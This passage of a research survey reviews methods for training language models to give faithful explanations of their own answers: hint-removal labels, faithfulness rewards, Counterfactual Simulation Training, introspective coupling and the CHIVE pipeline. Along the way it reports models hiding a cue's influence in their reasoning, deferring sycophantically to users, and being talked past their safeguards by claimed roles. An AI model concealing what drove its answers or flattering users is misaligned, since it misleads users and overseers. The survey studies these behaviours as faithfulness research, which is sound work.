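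The researchers also let the models use any number of words to explain their classifications of tweets. The pass rate for naming words rose from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 43.5% for the 13B model. Listing more words makes the test easier to pass, because removing half of a tweet is likely to change its classification. The researchers therefore compared explanations of equal length, from one word to five. The naming style was the only one in which the trained models did better at every length.

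Doi and colleagues also report consistent improvement when they tested models in a style of explanation other than the one used in training, but some of these results are based on very few explanations. After learning to name words in tweets, the 13B model produced only 175 valid redactions for 5,000 tweets, down from 1,291 before training. The corresponding model for headlines produced one. Models trained to redact words produced 96 valid replacements for tweets and 30 for headlines. Training in one style could make a model much worse at following the instructions for another, and the few valid explanations may have been for unusually easy inputs. The results for models that learnt to redact or replace words and then had to name them are more reliable because they are based on thousands of explanations.

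Doi and colleagues considered whether the models might be relying on fixed habits suited to the test. They found that a model trained on tweets often named words such as "not" and "hate" for tweets but switched to "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines, which rules out a memorised list of emotional words. The model could still be naming whichever word a sensible reader would consider most telling, without any knowledge of its own behaviour. A privileged access test would help to distinguish this from self-knowledge, but they did not run one.

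The researchers claim only "signs of generalization" to longer explanations and unseen tasks, and write that training "may" improve the ability to explain faithfully more broadly. They ran each experiment once, and they note that all the tasks were classification tasks and that they tested freer forms of explanation only to a limited extent.

### Rewarding explanations that mention an influential word

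Some researchers use a measure of faithfulness as the reward, so nobody has to write the correct explanation in advance. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper. They inserted a random word, such as "secretly", or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. The model answered and then explained its answer in free text. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or omitted one that had not, and 0 otherwise.

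They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on two datasets and also tested them on two others. The table shows the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned the insertion.

| Insertion | Model | Training datasets, new items | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |
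| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Cheah and colleagues write that transfer to new datasets was consistent, but these figures show a substantial gain only for opinions. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. In the text, they report a correlation of 0.18 when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on random words and tested on opinions, and they treat this as a sign that the model had learnt an abstract rule. In the results table, however, 0.18 is the correlation for the reverse direction, and the correlation for the direction they describe is only 0.06. Qwen3-8B showed no clear transfer in either direction.

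They also trained models by ordinary finetuning to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed the answer. These models learnt to detect influence on the kind of data they had trained on, but usually did not mention that influence when asked for an explanation. A typical reply was that the inserted word did not affect the decision. The training therefore did not transfer from yes-or-no questions to open explanations.

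### How far the labels can be trusted

All these methods are limited by the procedure that produced their labels. A model that reproduced every label would also reproduce the procedure's mistakes, and a test based on the same labels would count those mistakes as correct.

Labels made by removing a hint are the most accurate of those discussed here, because the model's answer without the hint is exactly what the explanation has to predict. But each label covers only one deletion. Suppose two hints in a prompt both favour A, and either would be enough to sway the model. Removing just one leaves the answer at A, so each hint is labelled as making no difference. An explainer trained on such labels would learn to report that neither hint mattered, although removing both would change the answer. The one-word labels have the same problem when a tweet contains two equally damning words.

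The way explanations are scored can also introduce errors. Cheah and colleagues detect mentions by searching for the inserted word. In one of their examples, adding the nonsense word "tutorially" to an option changed the answer. The trained model explained that the person in the story would not worry about giving directions in a "tutorially fashion". This earned the full reward, although it gave no hint that deleting the word would have changed the answer. The labels of influence also came from the model before training, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have risen partly because the model's decisions drifted towards those labels.

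Admoni, Amir and colleagues, in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, apply feature attribution to both the answer and the explanation, and compare which parts of the input were important for each. This avoids searching for particular words, but an explanation could depend on the right part of the input and still make a false claim about it. They also note that the amount of computation attribution methods require has limited large studies.

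A trained model can still do better than its labels if their errors are random, because it tends to learn the pattern that most of the labels share. Li and colleagues examined 100 of their explainer's feature descriptions with the lowest possible score. They attributed about 28 of the low scores to the explainer's errors and about 44 to vague or wrong labels. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", which the explainer correctly described as marking a contrast, while the label referred to computational processes. They also scored descriptions by how well a simulator could use them to predict the feature's activity. The explainer's descriptions did slightly better than the labels, with a correlation of 0.45 against 0.43.

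Doi and colleagues found a larger difference. When the 13B model replaced words in tweets, 59.5% of its explanations passed, compared with 43.5% of a sample of its training labels. The model may have learnt to choose better replacement words than the labelling prompt produced. In both cases, the researchers could see the improvement only because they had a second test that did not depend on the labels. Training would not remove an error that affects most labels in the same way, such as failing to detect two causes that can each produce the answer alone.

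Li and colleagues advise always checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Checking an explanation about a hint takes one more run of the model, with the hint removed.

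## Counterfactual Simulation Training

In Counterfactual Simulation Training, a method from Hase and Potts, a model answers a question with a chain of thought and then, in a separate conversation, answers an edited version of the question. A simulator reads the first chain of thought and predicts the second answer. Training makes the model more likely to write reasoning that leads the simulator to the right prediction, and less likely to write reasoning that misleads it.

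The procedure works with any kind of edit, including removing a planted cue and making more general changes to a question. It does not train a model either to follow cues or to ignore them. Bias-augmented consistency training taught models to ignore a user's suggestion, but a model trained by Hase and Potts can still defer to a Stanford professor as often as before, as long as its reasoning makes this clear.

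### The training loop

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers make pairs of questions. In the hint setting, one question contains a cue and its counterfactual is the same question without the cue. In the other setting, a language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least" or by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. These are called generic counterfactuals.
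2. The model answers both questions. It writes one chain of thought for each question with a cue, or 16 for each question with a generic counterfactual.
3. The simulator predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual twice, once with the chain of thought and once from the original question and answer alone. A chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction made with it is right.
4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites the unfaithful reasoning. It sees both questions and both answers, and has up to ten attempts to produce a text from which the simulator predicts correctly.
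5. The model trains on the faithful texts as examples to imitate and on the unfaithful ones as examples to avoid.

The researchers make the pairs of questions once, then repeat the other four steps for up to six rounds. They collect new answers and reasoning each round so that the labels match the model's current behaviour.

The reward for a chain of thought depends on both of the simulator's predictions:

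| Prediction with the reasoning | Prediction without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

The largest reward goes to reasoning that corrects the simulator's prediction. In the hint setting, this mostly happens when a cue has changed the model's answer and the model reports it, because the simulator rarely infers from the answer alone that a cue was decisive. The reward therefore encourages the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts found that setting this reward to 5 kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models, and that a higher value could increase it.

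For an input x with a faithful text (reasoning r⁺ and answer y⁺) and an unfaithful one (r⁻ and y⁻), training minimises

L = −R⁺ log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λ |R⁻| log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to a text, R⁺ and R⁻ are the rewards of the two texts, λ is 0.4, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The first term falls as the faithful text becomes more probable, and the second falls as the unfaithful text becomes less probable. (Hase and Potts print the same R in both terms. An unfaithful text has a negative reward, so the second term discourages it only if R means the size of the reward, as written here.)

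### What the model learns to write

In one example, a user describes eating the last donut after her husband had said he wanted it, asks whether this was morally unacceptable, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered "no", saying the offence was minor, and its reasoning didn't mention that her opinion had determined its answer. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer "yes", but then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no".

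This pattern comes from the rewriting instructions. If the cue changed the model's answer, the rewritten text has to argue strongly for the answer the model gave without the cue, state that the cue is the reason for switching, and end with the cued answer. If the cue made no difference, the text has to say so.

A model that follows the pattern first works out its own answer and then compares it with the cue. Its chain of thought therefore contains an estimate of the counterfactual answer, which the simulator only has to extract. This gives a reader more information than an admission that a hint was present, but it depends on the model being able to see in the prompt both the cue and the question that would remain without it.

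The rewriting prompt also describes the cue, so someone has to know the candidate cause of each answer before training begins, as in verbalization fine-tuning.

### Results by what was new in the test

| New in the test | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only (four datasets, trained cues) | gpt-oss-120b | G-mean up 31 to 48 points |
| Questions and cues (MMLU) | Qwen3-235B | G-mean from 35% to 70% |
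| Questions and cues (MMLU) | gpt-oss-120b | G-mean reaches 81% |
| Questions only, with cues that argue against an option (MMLU) | Qwen3-235B | G-mean from 53% to 57% |
| Questions only, with generic counterfactuals (SNLI) | gpt-oss-120b | Accuracy up about 2 points |

The four datasets in the first row are SNLI, two sets of moral questions from the ETHICS collection, and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Hase and Potts trained a separate model on each dataset, using at most 1,000 training questions, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. When the simulator saw only the model's answers, its score barely changed after training, so the gains came from the reasoning and not from a change in how the model responded to cues.

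The clearest result is on SNLI, where recall rose from 12% to 87% while the simulator wrongly inferred an influence on only 3% of the other items. A model that had learnt to cite the cue every time could not have produced such a low rate of false claims.

Training lowered the model's accuracy on questions without cues, usually by 1 or 2 points. Hase and Potts suspect that adding a reward for correct answers would prevent this.

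### Unseen cues

The six training cues were a comment marking an option as correct, a tick beside an option, a fabricated answer key, the same kind of key with a request to explain it, and endorsements by two named professors. The six cues reserved for testing included a claim that the model had given the answer before, a memory from school, a plea from a user whose boss was about to fire him, and the verdict of a ouija board. They sound very different from the training cues and come from much less reliable sources. But all twelve cues recommend one of the two options, so the pattern of working out an answer, noticing a recommendation and deferring to it fits all of them.

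With gpt-oss-120b, G-mean on the unseen cues reached 81%, but a crude rule could score as high. Suppose the cues point to the wrong option 80% of the time, the model would answer 90% of the questions correctly without a cue, and it reports being influenced whenever its answer matches the cue. The unseen cues flip 16% of the answers, and this rule catches all of them. But the model would have chosen the cued option anyway on 26% of the questions, and the rule produces a false claim of influence on each. These are 31% of the unflipped items, so specificity is 69% and G-mean is 83%.

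The 80% and the 90% are assumptions, and nothing indicates that the trained model followed this rule. For the trained cues, the SNLI result is evidence that it didn't, because following the rule would produce a false-claim rate far above 3%. But on unseen cues, a G-mean of 81% is not enough to show that the model can distinguish a recommendation that changed its answer from one it already agreed with.

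Chance also affects the results for the unseen cues more. Two runs of gpt-oss-120b on the same MMLU question disagree about 4% of the time. Some of the 16% of answers that changed with a cue would therefore have changed without it, and nobody could reliably detect those cases from an explanation.

### Rewriting, reinforcement learning and prompting

Hase and Potts also tried training without the rewriting step, which they call pure reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight chains of thought for each question and learnt from the simulator's feedback on each. G-mean on unseen cues levelled off at about 67%, compared with 81% with rewriting. Reaching a G-mean of 78% took more than ten hours, compared with two with rewriting. The average chain of thought grew from 137 to 187 words, compared with 133 with rewriting.

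One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already sometimes writes. If a model almost never admits that a cue changed its answer, eight attempts may include no admission to reward, but rewriting supplies one. The choice of simulator favoured reinforcement learning in this comparison. Hase and Potts used one that reasons before it predicts, and their other simulators gave much worse results without rewriting.

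Prompting helped less than training. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Other prompts, such as a request for exhaustive reasoning, helped less. The model could therefore already indicate to some extent when a cue was decisive, but it seldom did so without training.

Hase and Potts's method also outperformed verbalization fine-tuning on MMLU. Their model admitted more real influences and made fewer false claims. The drop in false claims is unsurprising, because their training penalises them directly. The test also suited their method, since it used the kind of simulator prediction that their training optimises. Turpin and colleagues designed verbalization fine-tuning to be followed by reinforcement learning, which the test did not include, so it doesn't show which method would better expose a model that had learnt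 to exploit cues.

### Model size

Hase and Potts compared three models from the Qwen3 family on unseen cues. Training raised the G-mean of the smallest model (4 billion parameters) from about 35% to 61%, and that of the largest (235 billion) from about 35% to 70%. The largest did not clearly beat the middle model (30 billion), whose explanations included both real and false influences more often.

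Larger models were therefore no more open about cues than smaller ones before training, but they improved more with training. The evidence for this greater improvement is weak because it comes mainly from the difference between one small model and two larger ones.

### Cues that argue against an answer

All the cues so far recommend an option. Hase and Potts also wrote four dissuading cues, which argue against an option. In two, a professor says the answer is not A. In the other two, a comment or an answer key marks A as incorrect.

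With only two options, "not A" carries the same information as "B". Dissuading cues also changed almost as many of Qwen3-235B's answers as persuading cues did (18% compared with 22%). Yet training raised G-mean much less for dissuading cues, from 53% to 57%, than for persuading cues, from 34% to 72%.

According to the appendix, the researchers trained the model on the four dissuading cues and tested it on the same cues with new questions. It scored perfectly on its training questions but hardly improved on the new ones. This failure to generalise to new questions is more basic than the one the abstract implies. The abstract says that the improvements do not generalise to dissuading cues, which could suggest that the researchers trained a model on recommendations and tested it on warnings.

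Hase and Potts link the result to earlier findings that language models handle negation badly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model followed negated cues such as "not A" when choosing an answer but could not learn to report that it had done so. Hase and Potts describe the rewriting as apparently successful and do not reach a conclusion about the cause.

This result makes it less likely that training on persuading cues creates a general ability to detect which parts of a prompt were decisive. A model with that ability should easily learn to report a warning. The results fit better with a narrower skill that works when the prompt contains an explicit recommendation.

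### Generic counterfactuals

Generic counterfactuals remove the planted cue. In one SNLI example, the premise is that a man with a backpack looks at white objects on the ground, and the hypothesis is that he is hiking. The counterfactual places him on a mountain trail. Both times, the model answered that the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

Before training, the model reasoned in the original question that the man might be on a street. From this, the simulator wrongly inferred that a mountain trail would change the answer. After training, the model wrote that he could just be standing there, and the simulator predicted correctly. The new reason applies to both questions, but one pair of questions is weak evidence that it describes the model's thinking any better.

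Across the datasets, the improvements were small and did not always come from the reasoning. To isolate the reasoning's contribution, Hase and Potts subtracted the simulator's accuracy without the reasoning from its accuracy with it. This difference rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on ETHICS-justice, where the model judges whether a claim about fairness is reasonable. Both increases were statistically significant.

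On ETHICS-commonsense and the law questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, even without the reasoning. Explanation-consistency finetuning had a similar effect in 2024, changing answers to agree with explanations that stayed the same. On MMLU, the simulator's accuracy fell slightly both with and without the reasoning.

Hase and Potts suggest that MMLU is less suited to this test because it mostly asks for specific knowledge. A model's reasons for an answer about one historical event are little help in predicting whether it will correctly date another. On the other datasets, the model applies a similar judgement to each question, so its reasons for one answer are more likely to apply to another.

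Generic counterfactuals were also harder to train on. The rewriter succeeded almost every time with cues, but on at most 70% to 80% of generic items, even after ten attempts. It had the advantage of seeing the counterfactual, so it could mention facts relevant to it, while a model explaining a new answer in the test has to guess which related questions a reader might care about.

### The comparison of 35 points with 2

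Hase and Potts's abstract reports 35 points with cues and 2 with generic counterfactuals, but the difference is a poor measure of how much the hint setting overstates the benefit of a training method.

One reason is that the metrics differ. The gain with cues on MMLU was 35.2 points of G-mean, whereas the results for generic counterfactuals are in accuracy. However, the paper's introduction attributes the 35 points to the SNLI experiment, and both the introduction and the abstract call them accuracy. Recall rose from 12% to 87%. Assuming a constant rate of false claims, a 35-point rise in accuracy would require the cues to have flipped about 47% of the answers, but on MMLU the training cues flipped 35%.

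The gain in recall for cues can be roughly converted to accuracy and compared with the gain for generic counterfactuals. If recall rises by 75 points and the rate of false claims stays the same, accuracy rises by 75 points times the share of answers that the cues flip. That is 26 points when the cues flip 35% of answers, and 12 points when they flip 16%. Training therefore improved accuracy much more for cues than for generic counterfactuals, but the size of the gap depends on how often the cues flip answers.

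The items also differ in that Hase and Potts selected the generic counterfactuals, but not the questions with cues, for disagreement between the model and the simulator. They did this so that the simulator would have to rely on the reasoning.

This selection could affect the gain in either direction. It leaves more room for a good explanation to help, which makes a gain of 2 points look worse. But it may also favour questions on which the model is confused or nearly undecided, and no explanation can predict an answer that is nearly random. The researchers noticed that models were often uncertain on these datasets, so they took the majority of three answers to each counterfactual, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

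The most important difference is what the model has to explain. With a cue, it can see the one piece of text that will be removed and can write down what it would answer without it. With a generic counterfactual, it has to state reasons that also hold for a question it has not seen. Each gain comes from a model trained on the task it was tested on, so neither measures transfer from one task to the other. The 2-point gain after direct training means that generic counterfactuals are hard to learn from, but it does not measure how well a model trained on cues would do on them.

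### Transfer between the two kinds of counterfactual

Hase and Potts come closest to answering that question in their discussion of limitations, where they write that they "do not see transfer between cue-based counterfactuals and model-generated counterfactuals". They add that they trained models separately on the two kinds of counterfactual.

No experiment in the main text or appendix trains a model on one kind of counterfactual and tests its explanations on the other. The additional experiments vary the amount of training data, the reward, the rewriter, the simulator and the cues, but always within one kind. The remark could refer to a test that the researchers ran but did not report, or only to a lack of evidence for transfer. It includes neither the size of the effect nor the direction of transfer.

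There is good reason to expect little transfer from cues to generic counterfactuals, since a model that has learnt to say when it defers to a recommendation has nothing to report when the prompt contains none. Transfer in the other direction is harder to predict. A model trained on generic counterfactuals to give reasons that hold across related questions might also admit that a suggestion mattered, but its training would include no examples of such an admission. Hase and Potts expect that training for faithful reasoning may need a wide variety of data to cover the settings that matter.

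## Training on fixed explanations while behaviour changes

Training a model on thousands of explanations may also change its answers to ordinary questions, so by the end it may have learnt to describe an earlier version of itself. To deal with this, Hase and Potts collected new answers in every round, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* kept the model being explained frozen.

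In June 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether the labels need updating as a model's behaviour changes. They trained models on fixed explanations of the original model's behaviour, with a penalty for changing that behaviour. The trained models still changed somewhat, and their explanations fitted their new behaviour better than the behaviour described in the labels. The researchers call this introspective coupling. They use "introspection" to mean only that a model's explanations match its outputs, and do not claim that the model is aware of its own processing.

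### The training objective

The researchers first collect two sets of data from the original model, M₀. One contains its answers to ordinary inputs. The other contains questions about the effect of removing a cue, each paired with the reply that is correct for M₀. Training a model M then minimises

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

where E[·] is an average over the data. The first term falls as M gives a higher probability to the correct explanation e of each question q. The second compares the probabilities that M₀ and M give to the answers y to an ordinary input x. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments and 0 in a comparison without the penalty.

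The penalty limited the change in behaviour but did not prevent it. On multiple-choice questions with a hint, the trained model gave the same two answers as M₀, with and without the hint, about 80% of the time. The remaining questions make it possible to tell which version of the model an explanation describes, as in this example:

| Version of the model | Answer with the hint | Answer without it | Correct reply |
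|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | B | It would change to B |
| Trained | B | B | It would not change from B |

A trained model would give the first reply if it had only learnt to reproduce its labels, and the second if its explanations had changed with its behaviour.

### Results on three tasks

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and trained a separate copy for each of three tasks:

- **Hinted MMLU.** The researchers added hints to 14,042 questions and kept a tenth for testing.
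- **Moral judgements.** There were 24,966 Reddit posts, again with a tenth kept for testing. The cue is an instruction before the post that refers to the writer as "the person", which frames the story in the third person.
- **Refusals.** GPT-5 wrote the users' roles, which included a certified sex-education teacher and an assistant at a children's homework programme. Training used 14,624 harmless requests and 8,812 harmful ones.

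An explanation counted as correct only if it both stated whether the output would change and named the resulting output. On all three tasks, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour more often than its original behaviour. When the two behaviours required different explanations, the model's explanations matched the current behaviour 79% of the time on MMLU, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals.

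These percentages cover a minority of the test questions. On MMLU, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. Based on these figures, the correct reply probably differed between the two versions of the model on about 15% of the questions and was the same on the rest.

The lower figure for refusals has at least two possible causes. The model has to predict a property of a long response instead of a single letter, which Binder and colleagues also found difficult for models. The labels are probably noisier too, since some apparent changes in behaviour may be random differences between sampled responses, which no explanation could predict.

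Before training, the model explained its own behaviour correctly only 14% to 18% of the time, even with a few worked examples in its prompt. Random guessing would do better on two of the tasks, which have two possible outcomes and so only four possible replies. Part of the problem was probably the format. In a later test with invented questions, the untrained model tended to name the hinted answer when it should have named the answer it would give without the hint. The large rise from this baseline therefore includes learning how to reply. Learning how to reply cannot explain why the trained model's replies matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, because the same replies were compared with both.

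### Could the new behaviour just be easier to explain?

Guo and colleagues found that the mix of changed and unchanged answers on MMLU stayed about the same, and that the model identified both kinds well, with F1 scores above 88. This is evidence against the possibility that the explanations matched the current behaviour better because training had made that behaviour simpler, for example by making the model follow every hint.

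They also trained a fresh copy of M₀ on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. If the new behaviour were easier to explain, the copy should have learnt to explain it more accurately than the trained model explained M₀. The copy's accuracy was 78.5%, the same as the trained model's accuracy on M₀ and about 10 points below the trained model's accuracy on itself. The copy also explained its own behaviour better than it explained the trained model's.

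This is a demanding form of the privileged access test because the outsider starts from the same weights as the original model. The first model never saw labels describing its new behaviour, so its advantage can't come from them. A likely source is the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues suggested, because explanations that the model works out from its own answers will change when those answers do.

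### Shared internal computation

Guo and colleagues looked for this connection inside the model using activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another. They took pairs of MMLU prompts with the same hint but different behaviour, so that removing the hint would change the answer to one and not the other. They copied activations between the prompts, one layer and token at a time, and measured the effects on the model's answer and on its explanation. They scaled each effect as

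(patched score − score before patching) / (score on the source prompt − score before patching)

A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the result from the source prompt.

In the model trained with the penalty, the patches that most affected the answer also tended to affect the explanation most, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. Answering and explaining both require the model to read the same question and hint, which could produce some correlation on its own, but the low correlation in the original model suggests that this is not the main reason for the 0.89.

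The 0.89 figure concerns the answer given with the hint, but the explanation also depends on the answer without it, and the evidence for that part is weaker. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the second answer, they found a correlation only when the activations came from a prompt where removing the hint changes the answer and were copied into a prompt where it doesn't. They found none in the opposite direction and don't explain the asymmetry. This analysis is also noisier, because the patched parts of the two prompts no longer contain the same tokens.

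### The role of the penalty

Without the penalty, the result reversed on all three tasks, with the explanations matching the original behaviour better than the current behaviour. The model's behaviour had also changed much more. During training on MMLU, its pairs of answers agreed with those of M₀ only about 54% of the time, compared with 86% with the penalty. Most of this change came within the first 1,000 steps and affected the answers given with the hint. A weak penalty was enough to prevent the reversal. The explanations matched the current behaviour better at every tested value of λ above about 0.005.

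Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty in a preliminary experiment with their much more varied training data. The penalty kept Qwen3-8B's behaviour almost fixed and preserved its ability to reason at length, which explanation training without the penalty had degraded. But it did not make the model better at predicting the effects of edits to its prompts. Since the original and current behaviour were nearly identical, the experiment could not show whether the model's predictions would have followed a change in its behaviour. The result suggests that the penalty could be used to add explanation training after all other training without altering the finished model's behaviour.

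### How accurate the labels must be

Guo and colleagues suspected that the penalty works by keeping the model's behaviour close to what the labels describe. To test this, they generated new labels at every training step. A fraction ν of these labels described the model's current behaviour correctly, and the rest named a randomly chosen wrong answer. When ν was 0.7 or more, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than they matched the behaviour of the original model, M₀. When ν was 0.6 or less, they matched neither well. The model's behaviour agreed with M₀'s only about half the time throughout, so staying close to the labels mattered more than staying close to M₀.

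This experiment shows how much label noise the training can tolerate. It is not further evidence that explanations can follow behaviour without new labels, because the correct labels described the current model. The amount of noise the training can tolerate depends on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The researchers used five times the usual rate because noisy labels did little damage at the usual one.

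Another experiment produced the same effect with labels that fall well below the threshold. The researchers replaced some or all of Qwen3-8B's labels with labels describing Llama 3.1 8B, while the penalty still kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original. The two models' correct explanations agree on only 53% of the questions. With every mixture of labels, Qwen's explanations matched its own current behaviour better than the original behaviour of either model. However, the explanations were only 69% accurate when Qwen was trained on Llama's labels alone, compared with 88% when it was trained on its own.

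A model can therefore learn the task from another model's labels, but with considerably lower accuracy. Llama's labels may work better than one would expect from the 53% because their errors come from a model answering the same questions, whereas the errors in the previous experiment were random. The difference in learning rate may also matter.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the researchers' hypothesis. They tried six learning rates between 0.000005 and 0.0001. At the higher rates, the model's behaviour moved further from what the labels described. This should have weakened the effect, but the gap between how well the explanations matched the current behaviour and how well they matched the original behaviour grew. At the lowest rate, where the behaviour changed least, there was no gap.

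Arithmetic explains part of this pattern, because the gap can come only from questions on which the current and original behaviour call for different explanations, and a larger change in behaviour produces more of these questions. It doesn't explain why the gap stayed positive at high learning rates but reversed when the researchers removed the penalty, since behaviour changed a great deal in both cases. A wider gap also doesn't mean better explanations, as accuracy on the current behaviour fell as the learning rate rose, though more slowly than accuracy on the original behaviour.

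The method of training matters as well. LoRA is a form of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. The gap was absent or slightly negative at ranks up to 80, appeared at 96 and widened up to 256. The model's behaviour changed at all of these ranks, so a lack of change doesn't explain the failures. Guo and colleagues conclude that agreement between labels and behaviour is one factor among several. They make a stronger claim in a shorter abstract of the work for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, where they write that coupling occurs "only when" the labels remain similar enough to the model's behaviour.

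On hinted MMLU, the basic effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b, and smaller and larger versions of Qwen3.

### The need for behaviour that varies

Labels are also useless for training if nearly all of them are the same, whether "it would change" or "it would not change". The model can then be right almost every time by always giving that answer, so training teaches it little else.

Guo and colleagues encountered this with refusals. Safety training leads models to refuse nearly all harmful requests, whatever role the user claims, so the usual label is that the model would still refuse without the role. The researchers also included harmless requests, and they used some roles that pushed towards compliance and others that pushed towards refusal. They still found very few cases in which removing the role would change the output to a refusal, and the trained model never learnt to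 say that this would happen.

In these cases, the model complied with a request because of the user's stated role and would otherwise have refused. They include successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards by claiming to be, for example, a fiction writer. A developer investigating such an attempt would want to know that the claimed role made the model comply, but the better the safeguards work, the fewer examples there are to train on.

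### Explaining behaviour learnt from other training

In the main experiments, training on explanations changed the behaviour as a side effect. Guo and colleagues also changed it deliberately, by adding other training data that contained no explanations. Binder and colleagues had found that when a model's behaviour was later changed, its predictions of its own answers partly changed to match. Guo and colleagues instead did both kinds of training at the same time, and their model had to explain the effect of a cue.

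One set of added data consisted of nonsense questions, called "Jabberwocky". One asks which of four made-up labels the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen". The model learnt answers to some of these questions but received explanation training only on ordinary MMLU questions. It then correctly explained how hints affected its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. A second model, which had received the same explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions, explained the first model's answers only at chance level.

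The model's explanations were 79.8% accurate on new nonsense questions, for which it had received neither answers nor explanations. These questions have no correct answers. Without a hint, the model chose the four letters almost equally often, and with one, it followed the hint. To explain its answer, it therefore had to predict which letter it would have chosen without the hint. Random guessing would be right only about 25% of the time, so the result is good evidence that the model can predict its own arbitrary choices.

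The result on the nonsense questions is weaker evidence that the model can tell when a cue has influenced it. Because the model follows every hint on these questions, it only needs to check whether the hint matches the letter it would have chosen anyway, and never has to judge whether the hint was persuasive. The questions also have the same format, kind of hint and form of explanation as hinted MMLU. They fit the claim in Guo and colleagues' conference abstract that faithfulness extends to "regions of input space not explicitly supervised", but they differ from the training questions only in their content and in how the model arrived at its answers.

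The researchers also combined explanation training with more realistic data. For hinted MMLU, they added ordinary chatbot conversations or unusually warm and empathetic replies, which tend to make models more sycophantic. For refusals, they added general web text or blunt refusals of harmful requests. In all four cases the model's behaviour shifted, and its explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the original behaviour. They also fitted the new behaviour better than the explanations of a model that had received only the explanation training, so they had changed along with the behaviour.

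The researchers tested the general abilities of two of these models. The one trained on chatbot conversations scored within about 2 points of the original model on most tests. The one trained on refusals and web text lost about 5 points on a set of school mathematics problems and nearly 7 on a test of truthfulness.

These experiments show transfer to changed behaviour, which is different from transfer to a new setting. The model's behaviour has changed, but it still answers the same question about the same kind of cue. A developer who has trained a model to sound warmer could use its explanations to check whether a user's hint now affects its answers more. The developer would not learn from them that the model had also begun to praise bad business plans, unless the explanations were accurate about that kind of behaviour too.

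Guo and colleagues leave transfer between domains for future work, along with questions and replies that do not follow a fixed template. They trained and tested each model on a single task. They do not report testing the MMLU model on refusals, for example, although they already had the trained models and test questions to do so.

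## Training on thousands of investigated behaviours

Guo and colleagues knew the candidate cause of every output because they had planted it. Karvonen and colleagues instead started with unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and had an AI agent search for its cause by editing the prompt. They then trained models on the results of tens of thousands of these investigations. Their pipeline, published in August 2026, is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

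The trained models also became better at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answers, although the training had not targeted hints. As far as Karvonen and colleagues know, this is the first transfer to "a setting that is held out entirely". They describe earlier transfer as narrow, for example from one hint format or dataset to another.

### How the pipeline finds a cause

The pipeline has four steps:

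1. The model under study answers a large set of prompts, several times each. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Most of the others involve tools or system prompts.
2. A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected they are. The pipeline keeps behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of the responses. The second model also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
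3. An agent edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments on each behaviour, and a separate classifier answers the same yes-or-no question about every response.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline drops those with weak support.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma claimed that it returns 2 to 9, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The agent also tried other edits:

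| Edit | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

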